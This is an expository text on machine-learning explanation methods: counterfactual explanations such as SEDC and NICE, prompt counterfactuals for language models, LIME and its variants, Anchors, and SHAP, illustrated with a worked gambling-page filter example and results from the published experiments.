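Data on people's behaviour are sparse in much the same way as text, since a person visits only a few of the millions of sites on the web, just as a page uses only a few of the words in a vocabulary. In *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016) applied the definition to a linear model that used several million web addresses as features to choose whom to show a luxury retailer's advertisements. An explanation here is a minimal set of visits without which the model would not have chosen the person.

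They then added up the explanations over all the people to rank the sites for the model as a whole. eBay was 17th by weight but came first in this ranking because so many people visit it. To test the ranking, they kept only the top k sites, set all others to zero, and counted how many people the model still chose. For almost any k, the ranking by weight did only half as well.

Moeyersoms and colleagues found that a ranking based on Shapley values agreed almost perfectly with one based on counterfactual explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Their Shapley value credits a site only when adding it moves the person over the decision threshold, and counterfactual explanations depend on the same event. The agreement is therefore less surprising than they thought, even though the two ideas have very different origins. The result comes from one linear model, and it can't be assumed to hold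 for Shapley values that divide up the score.

The features of an image are pixels, which mean nothing to people individually, so Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, cut the image into segments and have SEDC remove segments instead of words. They kept the abbreviation but redefined it as Search for EviDence Counterfactual. Image classifiers usually choose among many classes, so the search removes the segments that most lower the current class's score until another class scores highest. In one of their examples, a model labels a picture "warplane" but changes the label to "wing" after a few segments are removed.

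The new class may not be the one the user had in mind. In a variant called SEDC-T, the user names a class and the search continues until the model predicts it. This helps explain, for example, why the model predicted one class rather than another. Vermeire and Martens acknowledge that the explanations may not be minimal, because image classifiers are non-linear, and suggest testing their subsets afterwards. They also recommend a time limit, because in theory there may be no removal that changes the class.

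There is no obvious way to delete a value from a table of mixed data, such as loan applications. Fernández-Loría and colleagues had adapted SEDC to such tables by replacing the value with the feature's average or most common value. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, instead took the replacement from a real case. According to *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on a software package of that name, NICE first finds the most similar case that the model correctly places in the other class. It then tries copying each of this neighbour's values into the original case, one at a time, keeps the one that does best on a chosen criterion, and repeats until the predicted class changes.

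Suppose a bank's model rejects a 39-year-old woman who earns $32,000, and the most similar applicant it accepts is 41 and earns $40,000. NICE replaces her age and her income separately with the accepted applicant's values. If the change in income is enough to reverse the decision, the explanation is that she would have got the loan with an income of $40,000. Unlike an explanation that lists words to remove, this one includes a new value for the feature.

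The search always succeeds, because in the worst case it copies every value from the neighbour, which was chosen from the other class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) notes that some methods present the neighbour itself as the explanation. Brughmans and colleagues care about this guarantee because of how organisations use such models. Belgian customs process around 9.5 declarations a second, and an officer who gets no explanation for a suspicious one may wrongly think the model is unsure. American law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Speed also matters, which counts against methods in the style of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). These search by following gradients, and the tree-based models that often do best on tables have no gradient to follow.

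The criterion can favour few changes, small changes, or a result that looks like a real case. Brughmans and colleagues report that NICE outperformed earlier methods on these measures across 40 data sets, but that realistic results required more or larger changes. NICE does not recheck whether a value it copied early on has become unnecessary, so its explanations need not be minimal in Martens and Provost's 2014 sense.

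### Prompts for language models

A language model produces text rather than a class, and the text can differ each time the model receives the same prompt. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) pass the text to a separate classifier that labels it as, for example, toxic or not. They treat the prompt as the input and the classifier's result as the output. Because the text varies, they run every prompt many times and compare the classifier's average output, or the share of bad texts, with a threshold.

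One of their prompts is "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Over 100 runs, GPT-2's stories were negative on average, though not every story was. Removing "horrible" raised the average sentiment score above zero, so that word is the explanation, even though many of the stories were still negative. If the requirement had been that negative stories almost never occur, removing "horrible" would not have been enough.

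The search resembles SEDC. It masks each word in turn with underscores and records those whose masking alone changes the decision. It then tries larger sets of the remaining words, skipping any set that contains an explanation already found. It stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. In longer prompts, it can mask whole sentences instead of words. Goethals and colleagues tried it on two fairly small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B.

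In their first case study, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier judged the stories' political leaning. Masking one word was usually enough to make right-leaning stories a minority. Some of the words were names such as "Trump", but for one headline masking "to" cut OLMo's right-leaning stories from eight in ten to one in ten, which is hard to explain. Some of these explanations are probably noise, because ten runs are very few. If a headline leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time, a new set of ten runs will fall below the threshold of five about one time in six, even when the masked word makes no difference.

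The words do carry a signal when pooled. Goethals and colleagues took 100 new headlines rich in the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their overall frequency. OLMo's stories for these headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, against 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", lowered the figure to 31.4%.

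The other two case studies gave weaker results. New prompts containing words from the explanations of toxic outputs produced toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for new prompts containing words from anywhere in the prompts that led to those outputs. Goethals and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. Paraphrasing the sentences in the explanation of a story's negative tone lowered the negativity score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31.

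Each candidate set needs its own batch of generated texts, so explaining a long prompt takes a lot of computation. Like the web-page filter with its default class, the method also finds no explanation if a model leans to one side whatever the prompt, because masking words doesn't change the lean. Goethals and colleagues suggest that this failure is still informative, because it points to the model rather than the wording of the prompt as the source of the bias.

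## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates how much each word on the gambling page added to the classifier's score. It fits a small linear model to the classifier's scores for altered copies of the page, and uses each word's weight in that model as the estimate. An advertiser couldn't work out these amounts just from learning that the page would have passed without "casino".

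### Why look only nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to help people decide whether to trust a single prediction or a whole model. A doctor, for example, has to trust a prediction before acting on it, and a firm has to trust a model before deploying it. Accuracy on test data is a poor guide in both cases, because test data often share the flaws of the training data.

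The LIME paper uses the example of an SVM that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts it wasn't trained on. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test posts had the same headers, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

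Local methods all rest on the hope that a complex model is simpler near one case. Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to match the model's behaviour only near that case. They also separate the features the model uses from the parts a reader sees in the explanation. Some text classifiers turn words into long lists of numbers that mean nothing to people. LIME can still explain such a classifier in terms of words, because it only needs to remove words and observe how the score changes.

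### The objective and the algorithm

LIME looks for the simple model that gives the smallest value of this sum:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

- x is the case, and ξ(x) is its explanation.
- f is the classifier, seen as a function that returns a score.
- G is a family of simple models, and g is one of them. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models.
- πₓ is the proximity weight, which is larger for copies closer to x.
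- L is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f near x.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of non-zero weights in g.

The loss adds up squared errors over the altered copies z, each multiplied by its proximity weight:

L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z′ is a row of ones and zeros that shows which parts of the case remain in the copy, and D is the distance between the copy and the original. The kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

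In practice the penalty is a cap: it is zero for a model with at most K non-zero weights and infinite for any other. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can understand, such as words.
2. Make N copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score.
4. Weight each copy by its proximity to the original.
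5. Choose K parts with lasso, a form of regression that sets weak weights to exactly zero, and fit the final weights by weighted least squares.

With 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees. It took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network, an image classifier.

### The gambling page in three neighbourhoods

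The gambling page has only three words, so LIME could use all eight combinations and avoid sampling error. If all eight count equally, a word's weight is the average score with it minus the average score without it. The four combinations with "casino" average 0.6 and the four without it average 0.2, so its weight is 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.3 for "bonus" and 0.1 for "welcome".

The fitted model predicts 0.8 for the full page, although the filter's score is 0.9. A linear model can't represent the extra 0.4 that the filter adds when "casino" and "bonus" occur together, so the fit spreads it over the two words. How it does this depends on how much the distant copies count:

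| Weight of a copy | casino | bonus | welcome | constant | prediction for the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Halved for each removed word | 0.467 | 0.367 | 0.1 | −0.078 | 0.856 |
| Divided by 100 for each removed word | 0.596 | 0.496 | 0.1 | −0.292 | 0.900 |

In the smallest neighbourhood, the weights approach the effects of removing one word at a time, which are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The simple model's prediction for the page is now almost exact, but it predicts −0.292 for an empty page, while the filter would give 0.1.

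The choice can affect what a reader expects the filter to do. If "bonus" is removed, the model fitted with equal weights gives the page 0.5, just enough to flag it. The model fitted with halved weights gives the page 0.489, which is too low. The filter itself gives 0.4 and lets the page pass. All three fits are arithmetically correct, and nothing about the filter determines which neighbourhood is right.

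### Text, images and tables

For text, LIME removes every occurrence of the chosen words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the standard software precisely. It makes 5,000 copies. For each one it draws a number between one and the number of different words in the document, with equal chances, and removes that many words at random. If t is the share of words removed and ν is the kernel width, the copy's weight is

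exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²)

An average copy has lost about half its words. At the default width of 0.25, such a copy still has a weight of about 0.5, compared with 1 for an unchanged document, so the neighbourhood is quite wide.

For images, the parts are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and LIME removes a patch by greying it out. Inception gave one picture a 32% probability of "electric guitar", 24% of "acoustic guitar" and 21% of "Labrador", and LIME fitted a separate model for each class. The guitar was acoustic, but the patches for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that patches can't explain some behaviour. For example, if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no particular patch is responsible because the tone covers the whole image.

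LIME handles tables in a more complicated way, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Explaining the Explainer*. It divides each feature's range into bins, by default four that each hold a quarter of the training cases. To create an artificial case, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then a value within that bin. The linear model's inputs record only whether each value falls in the same bin as the original value.

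Suppose an applicant earns $32,000, which falls in a bin from $25,000 to $40,000. LIME's weight for her income compares applicants in that range with all those outside it, both poorer and richer, so she can't tell from it how a higher income would affect the prediction.

### SP-LIME: choosing which cases to show

A few explanations can show how a model generally behaves, but only if they aren't all alike. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick") to choose a varied set of explanations for someone willing to read B of them.

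SP-LIME first runs LIME on many cases and puts the sizes of the weights in a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each word. The importance of word j is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|), so a word that helps explain many cases gets a high value. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME repeatedly adds the case that increases coverage most, until it has B cases.

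Suppose there are three pages. The explanation of the first gives a weight of 0.4 to "casino" and 0.3 to "bonus", that of the second gives 0.4 to "casino", and that of the third gives 0.2 to "poker". The importances are about 0.89 for "casino", 0.55 for "bonus" and 0.45 for "poker". SP-LIME picks the first page, which covers "casino" and "bonus". It picks the third page next, even though its weight is the smallest, because the second would add no new words.

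Finding the best set is computationally hard, but this step-by-step method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues left images for later work because a patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another.

### The original experiments

In their first experiments, which involved no human subjects, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using 1,600 of 2,000 book reviews and 1,600 of 2,000 DVD reviews. To test faithfulness, they used logistic regression models and decision trees limited to at most ten words per review, so that they knew which words each prediction used. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of these words on average, for both types of model and both sets of reviews.

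"Why Should I Trust You?" compares LIME with a greedy method similar to Martens and Provost's, which did much worse on the decision trees. Removing one word often doesn't change a tree's prediction, so the greedy method had little basis for choosing which word to remove. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the greedy method stops as soon as the class changes. If a classifier uses ten words and removing two is enough to change the class, the method isn't meant to list the other eight.

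In a second simulation, they labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it, and a simulated user had to detect this from the explanation. LIME beat the alternatives on every classifier and both data sets. This test also favours a method with weights, because the simulated user could subtract the untrustworthy words' contributions from LIME's prediction but had to distrust every greedy explanation that contained even one such word.

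The third simulation tested whether a user could choose the better of two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the data. In the training and validation sets, each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other, but in the test set it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. Over 800 runs, a simulated user who distrusted the artificial features picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method. SP-LIME helped most when the user saw only a few explanations.

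They repeated this choice with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who knew something about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. One classifier was the SVM for newsgroup posts. The other was the same kind of model, trained after someone had removed many of the misleading words. The collection's own test data pointed to the wrong one:

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on 1,638 religious and atheist web pages |
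|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Each setting had 100 people, and each person saw six words for each of six posts. Most people chose the cleaned classifier whichever method they saw, but the share was highest with LIME explanations of posts that SP-LIME had selected. The greedy explanations also worked well, so seeing any list of influential words provided much of the benefit.

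Other recruits improved the worse classifier by marking words that it should ignore. Ten people each saw ten explanations of ten words, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier separately for each person. Five new people then did the same with each of the ten classifiers, and five more with each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the third round. Accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds. Each person spent 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds took just under eleven minutes. Each chain of three people removed about 200 words when SP-LIME chose the cases, against 157 when the cases were chosen at random. No group marked words from a plain list, so we can't tell how much the explanations of single posts contributed.

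The best-known test of LIME used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students answered questions before and after seeing which parts of the pictures LIME highlighted.

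| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the sample is small, and no control group looked at the same pictures twice without the explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The flaw was also easy to find with LIME, because snow fills whole patches of an image and people recognise it at once. A classifier that relied on overall brightness would have been much harder to catch.

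### Noise, and the width of the neighbourhood

Two runs of LIME on the same case can give different weights because each run draws different copies. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that Tan and colleagues found two further sources of uncertainty: how near the copies are to the case, and how much the model varies from one case to another.

More copies reduce the noise from sampling. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for tables and a linear classifier, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of copies, n, halves the error. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the weights also converge for text, with any classifier whose scores are bounded. Their formula for the number of copies needed is useless in practice because, at the default width, it contains a factor of e¹⁶⁰, or more than 10⁶⁹. In their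 experiments, however, 100 runs with the default 5,000 copies on restaurant reviews of about 30 different words produced weights that clustered around the values they had calculated.

These values are sensible for simple models. If the classifier only checks whether a word is present, LIME gives that word a weight of one and every other word zero. If the classifier is linear, a word's weight is about 1.36 times its contribution to the score, so LIME ranks the words in nearly the same order in which SEDC deletes them. The factor is above one because the software rescales each document's word values to a fixed length, so removing some words raises the values of the rest.

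Using more copies does not determine how wide the neighbourhood should be. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width, and they show a review in which the weight of "came" is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. A reader would take the word as evidence against the prediction at the smaller width and for it at the larger ones.

Garreau and von Luxburg found a worse problem with tables. They used LIME to explain the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight more features that had no effect. At a width of 1, LIME correctly gave these eight features weights close to zero, but it gave x₁ about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, even though both matter equally. The bins cause this because LIME compares values of x₂ inside the case's bin with values outside it, both lower and higher. At a width of 0.53, the two groups have the same weighted average, so being in the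 bin seems to make no difference and x₂ gets a weight of zero.

They analysed a simplified version of LIME, which measures distance between the actual values and has no complexity penalty, and they assumed normally distributed data. Since the problem appears even for a linear function, they expect it to be worse for complicated ones. They also showed that the fitted model generally gives the wrong score for the case being explained, however many copies it uses. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) analyses the default software, which again ignores unused features and gives sound weights for linear functions, but can be misleading for models that divide the data into regions, as decision trees do.

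Some results connect LIME to the gradient, the measure that Baehrens and colleagues used. For a linear function on tabular data, LIME's weights are proportional to the gradient. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, reports that C-LIME, a variant for continuous data, gives the same explanation on average as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a case. For smooth image models, according to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), LIME's weights resemble integrated gradients (gradients added up along the path from a blank image to the real one), summed over each patch. Because LIME also uses points farther from the case, it can pick up a feature whose gradient is zero at the case itself. However, someone has to choose how far from the case those points should extend. KernelSHAP, a method built on the same regression, instead sets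 the weights on the samples by a formula from game theory.

### Copies unlike anything in the training data

LIME assumes that the classifier's scores for the altered copies are informative, but the copies can be unrealistic. "The movie was bad" may become "movie bad", and altering a row of loan data may produce a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A classifier that only counts words is unaffected by broken grammar, but one that reads words in order may give the broken sentence a score that has little to do with the original.

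Greying out a patch of an image may not remove the information in it. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) started with a photograph that Inception labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They kept only the patch with the largest LIME weight and filled each of the other ten with its own average colour. The probability fell only to 77%, because the outlines were still visible. When they filled the ten patches with black, the top label became "Siberian husky" at 59%.

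The same picture shows the limits of a linear model. The second most important patch had a weight of 0.3, but restoring it alongside the first raised the probability by only 4 points. Sokol and Flach replaced the linear model with a regression tree, which can represent combinations of patches and, under certain conditions, match the classifier's scores exactly. But the tree has to stay small to be readable, and the 11 patches can be combined in 2,048 ways.

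For text, a language model can fill the gaps with plausible words. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps some words unchanged and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 replace the others. It uses only 20 copies per text, half with replacements meant to preserve the predicted class and half with replacements meant to reverse it. An earlier method, LLiMe (2025), paraphrased the text freely, which changes many things at once and makes it hard to tell which one affected the score.

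The method was tested on 150 short texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, and its explanations were compared with words that people had marked as important. The figures below give the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random weights would score 0.5.

| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
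| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results to broken text that carries no signal. But a lack of signal should give a figure near 0.5, and LIME's figure on grammar is 0.255. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on grammar and 0.664 on hate speech, better than any method in the table. The cause must be systematic, possibly weights that refer to the opposite class, so the size of the improvement is doubtful.

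An explanation can agree with people's judgments without being faithful to BERT. LIME-LLM tends to mask words that already look important, such as strongly emotional ones, and the language model then chooses replacements meant to reverse the class. The explanation can therefore reflect which words the language model treats as important, and these are probably similar to the annotators' choices. The results also vary with the language model, and the sentiment figure drops to 0.578 with GPT-4.1.

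### Stabilised variants, and rules instead of weights

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, catalogue nearly fifty methods derived from LIME. They sort the problems these address into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency, and note that solving one can aggravate another. Several variants aim at the instability described above:

- S-LIME estimates how many copies a stable explanation needs.
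- DLIME groups the training cases into clusters and uses real neighbours of the case in place of random copies.
- BayLIME fits the linear model by Bayesian regression, so that prior knowledge can steady the weights.
- GLIME draws copies from a distribution concentrated near the case.
- OptiLIME searches for the kernel width that best balances stability against fidelity.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. DLIME's neighbours don't change from run to run, but if few training cases resemble the one in question, they may reveal little about the classifier's behaviour there. OptiLIME automates the choice of width, though someone must still decide what counts as a good balance. It's also hard to tell which variant works best, since Knab and colleagues found public code for only about half of them, and many papers compared their variant only with standard LIME.

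In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced Anchors, which doesn't use weights. Knab and colleagues describe its explanations as rules, such as "not bad" for a positive review. An anchor is a set of features that almost guarantees the prediction, even if the other features change. Its precision is how often the prediction stays the same among altered copies that satisfy the rule, and its coverage is the share of cases to which the rule applies.

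For the gambling page, "casino" alone is a poor anchor, because the filter flags only two of the four combinations that contain it. "Casino" and "bonus" together have a precision of 100%, since the filter flags the page with or without "welcome". This anchor shows the advertiser that the two words are enough for the page to be flagged, which LIME's weights of 0.4 and 0.3 don't show. The counterfactual explanations, {casino} and {bonus}, each contain only one of the two words. With more words, Anchors has to estimate precision from samples, so it doesn't provide the proof that Shih, Choi and Darwiche's method does. The estimate also depends on how the copies are made, as LIME's weights do.

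### When the black box is a language model

LIME fits its simple model to a number, and generated text doesn't provide an obvious one. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) makes small edits to a prompt and fits a local model to the resulting changes in the probabilities of different outputs. It measures how close an edited prompt is to the original with the Word Mover's Distance, which is how far the words of one text must move to match those of the other in a space where similar words are close together. Replacing a word with a synonym therefore counts as a small change, while LIME's usual weighting depends only on how many words are missing.

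*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to whole sentences instead of single words, arguing that deleting single words corrupts the syntax and mostly produces noise when a model writes freely. Deleting whole sentences keeps the copies readable and leaves fewer weights to estimate, but the explanation can no longer single out a word within a sentence.

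*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, doubts that any lightweight model can mimic today's large ones. This objection is weaker against LIME, because a local model only has to imitate the large one on variations of a single prompt. The number of queries LIME needs is a more immediate limit. *LAMP* (2025), which fits local linear models to language models' decisions, includes for comparison a version of LIME that queries the model on 50 variations of each text, a hundredth of the usual number. This version fits a weight for every word by ordinary least squares, so a text with 50 or more different words has more unknowns than variations, and many sets of weights fit the model's scores equally well.

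## SHAP: dividing a prediction among its features

On the gambling page, LIME gave "casino" a weight of 0.4, 0.467 or 0.596, depending on how much the distant copies counted. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that one set of weights is right, because only one rule for splitting a prediction into an amount for each feature meets a few reasonable conditions. They named the amounts SHAP values (SHapley Additive exPlanations) after Lloyd Shapley, the game theorist who published the rule in 1953.

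They start from a form that many explanations share:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₘz′ₘ

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it isn't, φᵢ is the feature's weight, and φ₀ is the base value, which is the score when no feature is known. Lundberg and Lee found that six existing methods produce explanations of this form. The six include LIME, the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and DeepLIFT, which traces a neural network's output back through its layers.

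### An average over every order of arrival

Shapley asked how to divide what a group of players earns together when each player's usefulness depends on who else is there. He imagined the players arriving one at a time and credited each with the increase in the group's earnings on arrival. That increase depends on the order of arrival, so each player's share is the average over all possible orders.

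For the gambling page, the players are the words. The page starts empty, with a score of 0.1, and the three words can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | casino adds | bonus adds | welcome adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| casino, bonus, welcome | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| casino, welcome, bonus | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| welcome, casino, bonus | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| bonus, casino, welcome | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
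| bonus, welcome, casino | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| welcome, bonus, casino | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The filter adds an extra 0.4 when "casino" and "bonus" appear together. SHAP credits this 0.4 to whichever word is added second, so on average each gets half of it. The base value and the three averages add up to the page's score: 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9.

With many features there are far more orders than subsets, so the usual formula groups the orders by which features have already arrived. Write v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are known, |S| for the number of features in S, and M for the number of features in all. Then

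φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. For "casino" it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for {bonus}, 1/6 for {welcome}, and 1/3 for {bonus, welcome}. The increases are 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6, which again gives 0.4.

LIME found the same three weights when all eight copies counted equally, because the filter has no term that applies only when all three words are present. If the filter had such a term, SHAP would give each word a third of the term's value, and LIME's equal-weight fit would give each a quarter.

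### The conditions, and a corrected proof

Lundberg and Lee named three conditions:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the weights add up to the model's score for the case.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets a weight of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its weight does not fall.

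The 2016 forerunner, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, also listed symmetry, which requires two features to have equal weights if they add the same amount to every set of other features. Lundberg and Lee dropped symmetry in 2017 because they thought it followed from consistency. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg's 2025 bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, showed that symmetry doesn't follow from consistency.

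His counterexample is a rule that removes the features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in the score. If the order for the gambling page is "casino", "bonus", "welcome", the weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. They add up correctly, and the rule satisfies all three of the 2017 conditions. But it can give different weights to features that contribute equally. If two features are worth 1 each on their own and 3 together, the one removed first gets 2 and the other gets 1.

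van Batenburg also found a slip in the formula that goes with the 2017 theorem, which counts feature i among the features that arrived before it. In one of his examples, the resulting weights add up to 1 instead of 2. (Lundberg and Lee had printed the correct fractions a little earlier, for an older method.) He restored symmetry, limited it and consistency to features that the case actually has, and proved that the Shapley values are then the only solution. The proof rests on a theorem that the economist Peyton Young published in 1985. The correction changes the list of conditions, but not the Shapley value itself.

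The gambling filter shows why only one set of weights satisfies the conditions. In a filter that contains only the term 0.4 casino × bonus, the two words are interchangeable, so symmetry and local accuracy give each of them 0.2. Adding the term 0.2 casino doesn't affect what "bonus" adds to any set of words, so by consistency the weight of "bonus" stays at 0.2. The total is now 0.6, so local accuracy gives "casino" the remaining 0.4. Adding the remaining terms for "bonus" and "welcome" doesn't affect what "casino" adds, so its weight in the full filter is also 0.4. The same steps give 0.3 for "bonus" and 0.1 for "welcome".

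Any other rule breaks at least one of the conditions. For example, a rule could divide the 0.8 equally among the words that have any effect, giving each 0.267. If the filter then stopped scoring "welcome", "casino" would add as much as before to every set of the remaining words, but its share would rise to 0.35, which breaks consistency.

### What an unknown feature is worth

A feature such as income can't simply be absent, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the mean score over cases that match the known features, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The base value is then the mean score over all cases in some background data.

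Suppose 80% of the background pages contain "welcome" and none contain "casino" or "bonus". The average background page scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Learning that this page contains "welcome" raises the expected score by only 0.02, since most pages contain it anyway. The weights of the other words stay the same:

0.18 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.9

Both explanations describe the same filter and the same page, but the first compares the page with an empty one and the second compares it with an average one. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]).

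Because the weights add up exactly, a chart can show them as bars that push the score up or down from the base value. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, the 2016 forerunner of SHAP, stacked these charts for many people in a census data set, where 2,000 decision trees predicted who earned over $50,000 a year. The paper reports that marital status was the most powerful predictor, and suggests that many people had stated the joint income of a couple.

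### KernelSHAP: LIME with different weights

LIME and Shapley's average look quite different, but Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values if one drops the penalty for complexity and weights each copy by

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose s) × s × (M − s) ]

where s is the number of features that the copy keeps. They call the method KernelSHAP. (Econometricians had found an equivalent result in 1988.) For the empty copy and the full one, the formula divides by zero. This infinite weight forces the fitted model to match the classifier exactly on both, which secures the base value and local accuracy. On the gambling page, the six other copies all have a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

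The formula removes LIME's arbitrary kernel width, but also its idea of a neighbourhood. With ten features, a copy that keeps one feature gets the same weight as a copy that loses one, and 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. A SHAP value therefore describes the feature's effect across all partial versions of the case, including nearly empty ones. The choice of weights can matter a great deal. In the 2016 forerunner, LIME's usual weights could even reverse the direction of a feature's effect for a decision tree with ten features.

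Using every subset of M features takes 2ᴹ values of v, more than a million for 20 features, so KernelSHAP samples the subsets. It estimates v for each subset by keeping the case's values for the features in that subset, filling in the others from background cases, and averaging the scores. With 2,000 subsets and 100 background cases, one explanation takes 200,000 runs of the classifier. Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used 3 of 100. Over 200 repetitions at each sample size, KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates for the same number of runs, because every run helps to estimate all the weights.

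### Why trees are easy and other models are not

No method can compute exact SHAP values quickly for every model, unless a large class of counting problems can be solved efficiently. Local accuracy means that subtracting all the exact SHAP values from the score leaves the base value, which is the model's average output. Suppose the model is a logical formula over many yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no. Its average output is the share of all combinations that make the formula true, and counting those combinations is a standard example of a problem with no known efficient method.

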